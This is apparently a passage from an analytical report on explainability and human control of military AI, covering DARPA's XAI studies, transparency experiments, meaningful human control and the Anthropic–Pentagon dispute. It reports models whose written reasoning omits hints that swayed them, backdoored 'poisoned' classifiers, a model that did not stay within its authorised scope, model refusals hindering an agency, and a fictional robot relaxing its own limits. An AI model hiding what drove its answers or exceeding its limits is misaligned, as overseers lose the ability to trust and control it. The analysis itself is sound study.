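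About 12,700 people took part in the experiments, according to Turek. Some 10,800 did so unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's crowdworking site, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. They helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse. Users trusted a self-driving system much more when they could give it advice than when it only explained its decisions.

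Turek's slides give no effect sizes for these conclusions, so it is hard to tell how much explanations helped. The programme also dropped its plan to test every team on common problems and used a wider range of tasks instead, so the methods are difficult to rank. By the end, its managers had concluded that no single kind of explanation would suit every user. They had also hoped for a computational model of how explanation works, but the programme's psychologists produced only descriptive ones.

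Some of the clearest gains from explanations were in debugging. A team at Carnegie Mellon University studied "poisoned" classifiers, which give wrong answers when they encounter a hidden trigger planted by an attacker. A person using the team's explanation tool detected these classifiers better than the automated systems available in September 2020. This fits Nathan Wood's view that explanations are most valuable to designers and troubleshooters, who have time to follow up on clues.

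DARPA's classifiers are now mainly of historical interest. The questions about users remain more relevant, partly because armed forces have since adopted systems that generate explanations of their own outputs in ordinary prose.

### Are readable models less accurate?

DARPA began by assuming that making a model more explainable makes it less accurate. A chart in Gunning's briefing plotted prediction accuracy against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees, which are chains of simple questions, at the readable but inaccurate end. If the chart is right, an army that insists on readable models will misidentify more vehicles.

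The chart was labelled "notional", meaning that it illustrated an idea and did not plot measurements. In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin objected that the chart used no actual data, and that it would be unfair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. She argued that carefully designed interpretable models can often perform as well as opaque ones, and that designers should use them for serious decisions instead of adding possibly false explanations to opaque models.

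Her case is strongest for structured data, in which every input is already a meaningful quantity. One of her examples is a short set of rules about age and past offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American courts. A military equivalent would be a radar track with a speed, heading, altitude and transponder code. For such data, an army should try a readable model first and give it up only if tests show a real loss of accuracy.

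Raw images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself, and a short list of rules is unlikely to find tanks among the millions of pixels in the drone photograph. Rudin and colleagues have built networks that classify birds by matching parts of a picture to stored examples, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. A person can see which patch of wing the network matched, but the network computes similarity from its own numerical representation of the patches, so the person may not know why they counted as alike.

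Explanation methods can also improve accuracy. Guided Zoom, a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, compares the evidence behind a new prediction with the evidence the network used in training, and can correct the prediction if they differ. Turek reports that it raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on pictures of aircraft and from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds. These modest gains do not refute the chart, because the network itself became no easier to read. The technique would probably not have caught the crop sprayer, since the classifier also relied on mud during training.

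### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Language models have made written explanations much more common in military software. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists US programmes that use language models for planning and decision support. Thunderforge, a pilot for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, generates possible courses of action and tests them in simulated wargames. Defense Llama is a version of Meta's model that Scale AI adapted for planning and for analysing adversaries. A staff officer can ask such a model to justify its proposal, and many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

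Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so an officer cannot assume that a detailed explanation reports what caused the answer.

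Another Anthropic team looked inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one, which is correct but was not the method it had used.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a partial defence of written reasoning later in 2025. When its researchers used clues that a model could exploit only by working through several steps, the written reasoning almost always revealed the clue. A model can easily leave out an influence that requires no reasoning, but a calculation that it can only do in writing is much harder to hide.

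If this holds for military tasks, an officer would have more reason to rely on the written reasoning behind a complicated supply schedule than on a paragraph justifying a quick label on a photograph. However, none of the three tests used military tasks, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the percentages may no longer apply.

### Operators of several unmanned vehicles

A true explanation does not always improve a decision. The most relevant experiments for military operators test displays based on the three-level transparency model. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants sent several unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, the software recommended Plan A, with Plan B as its second choice. The recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such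 as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the basic plans. The second added the software's reasons, such as the speed and sensor coverage of each vehicle, in a text box and a wheel-shaped diagram. The third also showed uncertainty, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in unknown ways. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), the Australian defence review of such studies, gives percentages for the second and third displays and their gains over the first. The top row and last column of this table are calculated from those figures.

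| Display | Accepted a correct recommendation | Rejected a wrong recommendation | Right decision overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plans | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| With reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| With reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Reasons helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones. Information about uncertainty made little difference to how often people accepted good plans but cut their acceptance of bad ones from 33 to 19 per cent, the rate that remained even with the fullest display. In targeting, this is the most valuable kind of improvement because wrongly accepting a recommendation can kill people.

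The experiment also tested explanations under favorable conditions. Bhaskara notes that the supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants received messages with intelligence and the commander's intent, which they could use to catch the mistakes. The officer looking at the crop sprayer may have no such message, and the explanation may be as faulty as the label.

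Other studies in the review found that more information can do harm. In one by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while they watched for threats and answered messages from headquarters. The software sometimes recommended a new route. When it added a reason, such as dense fog in the area, participants accepted fewer recommendations that they should have rejected. When it also stated how old that information was, most of that benefit disappeared.

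An hour-old report of fog might be out of date, but the display did not tell participants what to conclude from a report's age, and the researchers thought this had created ambiguity. Selkowitz and colleagues found a similar limit in a study of a robotic squad member. Predictions of what would happen next improved participants' understanding of the situation, but not when the display also showed information about uncertainty. Bhaskara concludes that the studies had not established how much information an operator needs, or which kind.

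### When explanations make bad advice more convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on people whose accuracy was similar to the AI's, a favourable case for teamwork because each can catch some of the other's mistakes. The teams outperformed both the people and the AI working alone, but explanations brought no further gain. Participants who saw explanations became more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The study had more than 1,500 participants, so chance is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit.

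A misleading explanation can have a much stronger effect. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who altered the explanations of a faulty system so that they cited acceptable reasons that had played no part in its decisions. The 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the system with these explanations than without them, although its wrong decisions were the same. The exact figure is uncertain with so few participants, but the danger is clear enough. A targeting officer would likewise see nothing wrong with an explanation of the crop sprayer that cited a gun barrel.

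These results seem to conflict with Turek's conclusion that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, and with Mercado's finding that explanations led operators to reject more bad plans. The difference may come from what the explanations contained. Mercado's displays gave operators facts and doubts to compare with other information, whereas an argument for an answer mostly gives people another reason to accept it. In the barn example, a heat map over the mud would prompt the officer to look again, but a sentence about a long barrel would not. This remains a hypothesis, because no experiment described here varied only the content of the explanations.

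Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the humans or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference to either result.

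The relative skill of human and machine mattered far more. In one set of experiments in the analysis, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone, they were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent; together they managed 69 per cent. In a bird identification task, the AI was also 73 per cent accurate, but people scored 81 per cent alone, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

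This result is troubling for armed forces because they most want AI for tasks in which it outperforms their staff, and those are the tasks in which human review tended to lower accuracy. The experiments measured performance on narrow tasks, and an officer may know things about a strike that no accuracy score covers, so the result does not by itself justify removing the reviewer. But it suggests that an explanation cannot make up for a reviewer's lack of skill in judging the target.

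The evidence on explanations has since become slightly more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation.

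That finding deserves some caution because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways, and the analysis tested many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers. The reported benefit was an improvement over people working alone, which explanations could produce by persuading people to follow an AI that was usually right. That would not help people when the AI was wrong.

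### How long explanations take to use

Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload when their displays showed more information. They contrasted this with earlier research, in which transparency had improved performance but made people slower and busier. Participants also made better decisions with the fuller displays, so they evidently used the extra information. Wright's convoy study likewise found no difference in response time.

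An earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues had a different result. Participants directed a group of soldiers and a robot from checkpoint to checkpoint and tried to save fuel and batteries. When the display gave reasons, they spent longer at each checkpoint but used less fuel. Adding predictions to the reasons cancelled part of the fuel saving and did not reduce the time spent at checkpoints.

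*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Narayanan and colleagues of 100 people, in which explanations that were longer, repeated variables or contained more separate ideas slowed people down and left them less satisfied. A coloured wedge in a diagram may therefore take an operator almost no time to read, while a paragraph from a language model could use up much of the time available for a decision.

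These studies provide little evidence about operators under severe time pressure. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that researchers still had to test whether time pressure or extra work would cancel the benefits of transparency. The participants are another limitation, since the 2024 analysis drew on doctors, students and crowdworkers, and most people in DARPA's studies worked alone online. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so online studies could understate what trained staff would gain. A better test for military use would give serving targeting officers a fixed number of seconds per recommendation and include some wrong explanations.

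## What it means for an operator to control a system

Suppose the officer looking at the photograph of the barn realises from the mud that the "tank" is a crop sprayer. If an attack drone is already flying towards the barn, the discovery is useful only if someone can turn the drone away, which depends on the drone's manageability. A system can be intelligible without being manageable. For example, a pilot may know exactly how a heat-seeking missile behaves and still have no way to call it back.

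### The parts of manageability

Control begins before launch, when the commander sets limits. The commander might allow the drone to attack only armoured vehicles, only inside a square five kilometres wide, and only for forty minutes. Once the drone is flying, the operator watches its position, its chosen target and any signs of trouble. The operator can redirect it to another target or interrupt it, for example by making it break off and circle. Correcting the system means removing the cause of a mistake, perhaps by deleting the false "tank" label so that the next drone does not attack the sprayer too. If the software keeps making the same mistake, the commander can withdraw it from use.

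An operator must be able to interrupt a system to control it, and must be able to watch it to know when to interrupt. The abilities needed for control also tend to be divided among different people. The commander sets the limits, the operator has the abort button, and only an engineer may be able to correct the software.

Controlling decision-support software involves the same parts, but withdrawing a mistake can be difficult. An officer can remove the barn from a target list in seconds. By then, an artillery unit may have copied the list, and another program may have used it to plan the next day's flights. Deleting the original entry does not change the copies, so someone has to know where the list went.

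### The time condition

All of this has to happen quickly enough. An operator can stop a system from doing harm only if:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to send the command + time to halt < time to irreversible harm

The time on the right starts when the system begins to go wrong, which may be well before anyone sees a warning. For example, if the drone selects the crop sprayer from 1,000 metres away and flies at 50 metres per second, it will strike in 20 seconds. The operator takes five seconds to notice the choice, six to work out that it is wrong and three to decide to abort. The command takes one second to arrive, and the drone takes two to turn away. These steps take 17 seconds in total, so the drone avoids the sprayer with three seconds left.

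An explanation can raise or lower this total, so intelligibility and manageability compete for time in some designs and support each other in others. If the operator spends five extra seconds reading a paragraph about the vehicle's long barrel and low profile, the total rises to 22 seconds and the abort command arrives too late. If a heat map draws the operator's eye to the mud and cuts the diagnosis from six seconds to two, the total falls to 13 seconds.

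Even if the average were 17 seconds, a designer who wants the condition to hold nearly every time would have to plan for slower cases. Some operators are slower than others, and all of them are slower at four in the morning.

With decision-support software, hours may pass between a false entry appearing on a target list and the strike, so operators usually have time to send a correction. Noticing the error takes longest, because a false entry can look just like a true one.

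Some definitions of human control already include time. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, describes a common requirement that operators have enough time to understand incoming information and act on it. The paper adds that this time must be balanced against the military advantage of acting. A commander may decide that the advantage is worth more than the chance to intervene, but that commander has then given up the ability to stop the weapon and should not call the decision a balance.

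### Approval and veto

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published a scale of ten levels for dividing work between a person and a computer. They were studying undersea robots, but researchers have since applied the scale to aircraft, factories and weapons. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or recommends one, and the person acts. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports to the person afterwards.

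Levels 5 and 6, in the middle of the scale, matter most for weapons. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level 6, it announces the action and goes ahead unless the person stops it. These correspond roughly to having a human in the loop and on the loop. The original scale gives the person at level 6 plenty of time to object, but Sheridan and two colleagues revised it in 2000 to allow only a restricted time for a veto, which is closer to what a weapon's crew would get.

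Approval and veto differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose the software proposes ten targets a minute and the operator can check six. If each attack needs approval, four targets a minute go unattacked, and some of them may be enemy vehicles that escape or fire first. If each attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, the drones attack four targets a minute that nobody has checked. Being too slow puts the operator's own side at risk in the first case and possibly civilians in the second.

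A veto can still be better than required approval. The gun that defends a ship against missiles would be of little use if it waited for approval while the crew argued about a radar track, and firing unnecessarily over empty sea harms nobody. Required approval suits attacks in which a mistake is worse than a delay.

A single system can also operate at several levels of human control at once. The software in the brigade's operation might find and rank vehicles without human approval but require it before a strike. Its label would be "human in the loop", although nobody approved the ranking that determined which vehicles the officer saw first.

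### How many drones can one person manage?

Armies hope to have one person supervise many vehicles. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, who studied human-robot interaction at Brigham Young University, developed a simple estimate of how many:

number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore acceptable performance. If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to nine others before returning to it, for a total of ten drones.

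If the operator reads an explanation each time and takes 20 seconds instead of 10, the formula gives 90 ÷ 20 + 1 = 5.5, so one person can manage at most five drones. The army would then need a second operator to fly the same ten drones, or would have to fly only five.

However, that calculation assumes that the explanation does not affect the drone's next flight. If the explanation helps the operator understand the drone and give it better instructions, the drone may be able to fly longer without help. With a neglect time of 180 seconds, the formula gives 180 ÷ 20 + 1 = 10 drones, as many as without explanations. Experiments would need to test whether this happens in practice.

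The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that drones need attention one at a time, whereas in combat several may need it at once. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell later extended it to include waiting time, such as when a vehicle is in a queue or the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Adding these delays lowers the number of vehicles a person can handle.

The formula gives the number of drones a person can keep useful, which may be more than the person can stop from making a bad strike. With ten drones, the operator looks at each one for 10 seconds and away for 90. The drone that picked the crop sprayer as its target needed 20 seconds to reach it, so it could choose and strike while the operator was looking elsewhere. Flying only five drones would not solve this by itself, since each could still fly unwatched for 90 seconds. The operator would need an alarm that reliably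 went off when a drone made a bad choice, or the drones would have to wait for approval before attacking.

### Meaningful human control

The time condition and the vehicle formula are narrow tools. The best-known broader standard proposed by diplomats and philosophers is "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was central to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

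Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, then philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave the term its most influential definition in 2018. They built on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are morally responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does.

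A landmine shows why they wanted both tracking and tracing. The officer who lays it may understand perfectly how it works and accept full responsibility, which satisfies tracing. But the mine explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier, so it fails to track the officer's reasons for laying it. A targeting program that always distinguished soldiers from children, but that nobody understood, would have the opposite problem. It would track the right reasons, but no one could properly answer for it.

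Neither condition requires an abort button, so a weapon could in principle meet both while nobody watched it, if it responded reliably to the right reasons and someone understood it well enough to take responsibility. An operator might also steer a weapon by hand and still fail the tracking condition because the video feed was too poor to show who was in a targeted house. Manageability is therefore only one way to achieve meaningful human control, though an important one when nobody can be sure that a weapon responds to the right reasons.

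Critics mostly object that the standard is vague. According to Liu and Xu, the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous, and states and campaigners broadly agree on the ideal but disagree about how to put it into practice. The tracking condition illustrates part of the difficulty. Testers can measure whether an operator stops a drone within 20 seconds, but to test whether the drone tracks the relevant reasons, someone must first decide whose reasons count, and the designer, the commander and the legal adviser may disagree.

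Liu and Xu think the term is still useful because it gives supporters and critics of autonomous technology a common position. That helps in negotiations, though it is hard to tell whether the two sides agree on more than the phrase. Hepworth and colleagues note that the United Nations group of government experts has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording adds judgment and context but doesn't specify how much control is enough in any context.

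### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that it is paradoxical to buy autonomous machines and then limit their autonomy so that a person can keep intervening. Constant supervision also slows the machines and depends on radio links that an enemy can disrupt.

The alternative from Hepworth and colleagues extends mission command, an approach with roots in the Prussian army. A commander states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to accomplish it. The machine would become one of these subordinates. Devitt proposed an earlier version in 2023, based on the advance directives in which patients state how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. The newer version relies instead on the norms and controls that already govern a military unit.

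A fictional story illustrates the proposal. A robotic ground vehicle must take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital, and its commander picks the second of three routes, which is partly hidden by trees. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down on its own, because this adds only 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it while the vehicle is on its way.

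The story makes a good case for delegation. The soldier might have died while the vehicle waited for a signal, and a human driver would probably have moved too. But the machine also relaxed one of its limits when nobody could stop it. Few commanders would approve if an attack drone lost its link and searched for targets outside its permitted area because it inferred that this served their broader purpose. What a machine should do by default when it loses its link depends on which mistake is worse, and in the story both waiting and moving carried risks for the same patient.

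Hepworth and colleagues also argue that there is always a chain of responsibility, because people decide to deploy every such system. This addresses the worry that nobody will be accountable. It is less help to an operator who sees the machine going wrong, since being responsible for an outcome does not mean being able to change it. Meaningful human command is most persuasive as a description of how to set limits beforehand, but it still needs an account of what happens when those limits turn out to be wrong.

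### Jammed links, locked modes and disobedient software

When an enemy jams a drone's radio, the operator can no longer watch, redirect or interrupt it. In the time condition, the time to send a command becomes infinite, so the operator's skill and speed can't help. The only remaining control is through the instructions the commander set before launch, including what the drone does when it loses contact.

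Every default for a drone that loses contact with its operator has a drawback. If the drone flies home, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it continues, the operator can't call it off, even though the situation may have changed. The Pentagon's 2012 rule for semi-autonomous weapons is a compromise that allows them to pursue only targets an operator has already selected. This works well against a bridge but less well against a vehicle, which may have driven away and been replaced by a school bus, unless the drone also abandons the attack after a short time. The difference between approval and veto also matters most when contact is lost, because jamming prevents an attack that needs approval but removes the operator's chance to veto one.

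A weapon that can act alone but must wait for approval raises a different problem, because someone can lift the restriction. Anduril's Altius drone is roughly this kind of weapon, based on how the company's chief executive described its use. While the restriction holds, the operator has as much control over each attack as with a less capable weapon. How secure that control is depends on who can lift the restriction, whether the operator can see that someone has lifted it, and how quickly anyone can restore it. A unit under attack with a failing radio link would be strongly tempted to let the drones act alone.

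Such a weapon does have one advantage over a simpler one. Each time the operator rejects a proposed target, the log records an attack the weapon might have carried out by itself. If the operators are competent, these records are some of the best evidence a commander could have about whether to allow more autonomy.

The approval requirement is strongest if it sits outside the software that picks the targets, for example in a separate circuit that withholds the firing signal. It is weaker if it is only an instruction to that software, because the software may not follow it. In September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose language model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An officer who wants such a model to draft orders but not send them has more control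 if the model has no access to the network that carries orders than if it is only told not to send them.

### Limits held by the vendor

Companies that build models can also set limits on their use, and Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over such limits in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred the Pentagon from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

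On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

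The Pentagon argued that a private company should not be able to limit lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. If that is accurate, the time needed for a telephone call would have counted towards the time condition for an urgent request. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, similarly criticised the California court for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military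 uses of its technology".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

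The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic could physically do, and the evidence in the California case favoured the company. The court found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or access, alter or shut down a model once it was deployed. Changing Claude required training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before approving it for use. The government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door. The court also found no evidence that the company had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

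Anthropic could not switch Claude off during a mission. But a model may refuse a request that its developer trained it to refuse, and an operator cannot retrain it on the spot. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem, but a targeting team would not have had time to wait for a fix. The risk of such refusals is the Pentagon's most persuasive point about manageability. However, it applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

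Anthropic's argument about reliability is also about control. If Claude could not select targets dependably, removing the contract clause against that use would permit it without giving operators any better means of controlling the system. It doesn't follow that the developer should judge whether the model is dependable enough. The Pentagon can run its own tests, knows more about the intended use, and has to answer for the result, while the developer knows more about how the model tends to fail.

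Hegseth relied on two laws, and so far each side has won in court on one of them. On 27 August, the California court struck down the designation under the first law. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the company did not meet that law's definition of a supply chain risk. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the majority held that this law requires no bad intent, and that it was enough for the Pentagon to reasonably fear that Claude might cost lives by refusing to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

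The appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the decision would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

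Anthropic has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The designation upheld in September remains in force, and the Pentagon can order contractors to stop using Claude in their work for it.

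The White House had responded before either ruling with NSPM-11, a June 2026 memorandum that forbids suppliers to disable or materially modify military AI without the government's approval. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that observers largely consider the rule on ending contracts a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

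The California court found that Anthropic had no way to disable a deployed model anyway, so the threat of losing contracts is likely to affect suppliers more than the ban on remote interference. The ban also covers helpful changes. If a developer discovers that its model mistakes crop sprayers for tanks, it needs the government's approval before it can correct the version soldiers are using. This protects soldiers from careless or unwanted updates, but until the government approves the correction, they have to work around a fault the developer already knows how to fix.

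## Why armed forces want speed, and where they need it

Armed forces want AI partly because it is fast, but they use "speed" to mean several different things, and human review slows only some of them.

### Reaction time, tempo and throughput

Reaction time is the time between the first sign of an attack and the defender's response. The attacker sets the deadline, because the defender can stop a missile only before it hits.

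Tempo is how quickly one side completes its decisions compared with the other. The idea comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, who described fighting as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act (OODA). A force that goes round the loop faster changes the situation before its enemy has finished reacting to the last change. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, match Boyd's steps to the parts of any decision. Observing collects data. Orienting is mostly prediction, by which they mean filling in missing information, as when software infers that a shape under a tree is a tank. Deciding takes judgment about what matters and what is worth risking, and acting carries out the choice. They add that the loop is a simplification because real organisations do these steps in parallel.

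Throughput is the number of targets a force can process in a day. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports on a Georgetown University research centre's study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used AI to direct artillery. The centre found that the corps did this as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history, with 2,000 fewer people. The finding does not show that anyone decided faster about any single target.

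Adding officers lets a force check more targets without shortening each review. If a review takes 30 minutes, one officer can check 16 targets in an eight-hour shift, and twenty officers can check 320. But adding officers does not speed up the reaction to a missile in the same proportion.

### A missile over the horizon

The defence of a ship against missiles is the clearest case in which seconds count. The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. With heights in metres, a standard estimate of the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it is:

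distance ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 25 metres above the sea and a missile flying 5 metres above it, this gives 4.12 × (5 + 2.24), or about 30 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 100 seconds. At 850 metres per second, it takes about 35 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to confirm that the object is real, and the ship has to hit it at least 5 kilometres away with an interceptor that takes 8 seconds to get there. The slower missile reaches that distance after 83 seconds, which leaves the crew 65 seconds to decide. The faster one reaches it after 29 seconds, which leaves 11 seconds. If four fast missiles arrive together and the crew considers them one by one, it has less than 3 seconds for each.

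With so little time, the crew can at most keep a veto, so people have to make most of the decision earlier. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that people can specify their judgment in advance when they can define the conditions for acting precisely. Here the captain can decide hours before an attack that the guns may fire at anything approaching at more than 200 metres per second at an altitude below 50 metres. Airliners fly that fast, but usually about ten kilometres up. The rule would also allow the guns to fire at a friendly jet flying low, so someone has to keep friendly aircraft away or make sure the system can recognise them.

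Navies can also gain time by seeing the missile earlier, since part of the shortage of time comes from where they put their radar. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres has a line of sight to the missile from 400 kilometres away, which gives nearly eight minutes even at the higher speed. However, a small missile is harder to pick out above the waves at that distance, and keeping aircraft in the air is expensive.

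### A building that stays where it is

Speed matters much less in a planned strike on an ammunition depot. The staff may have known about the depot for months, and the aircraft won't take off until tomorrow night. Software might do an analyst's six hours of work in ten minutes, but the bombs will fall at the same time either way. An officer could spend two more hours checking the target without losing any military advantage, and might discover that the depot closed last year.

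For fixed sites such as schools, a machine's speed could be used to make extra checks. The mistaken US strike on the school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help prevent such mistakes, for example by comparing a target with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to look at.

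Many targets are less urgent than the missile but more urgent than the depot. A rocket launcher may fire and drive away twelve minutes later. If a weapon takes seven minutes to reach it, people have five minutes to decide. Missing that deadline is less serious than failing to stop an incoming missile. The launcher escapes and may fire again, but the brigade may also find it again.

A headquarters may still have to rush its decisions about striking depots if it has 300 to review by Friday. That pressure comes from the workload. The commander can relieve it by assigning more reviewers, accepting a later date or striking fewer depots, but the captain of a ship under attack has none of these options.

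### The argument for thinner review

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes a fairly careful case for reducing human review. It argues that AI can cut the time taken by the "observe" and "orient" steps to almost nothing, but that the decision loop runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An adversary that lets the machine decide will therefore be far faster.

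The piece starts with cyber defence. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. The average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. A defender whose software writes a repair could lose the network while waiting for someone to approve it. The piece acknowledges that lethal decisions are harder and does not call for a rush to full autonomy in them.

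Applied to weapons, the argument has three premises:

1. The side that completes its decisions faster wins.
2. Human review is what keeps those decisions slow.
3. The speed gained from thinner review is worth more than the errors it lets through.

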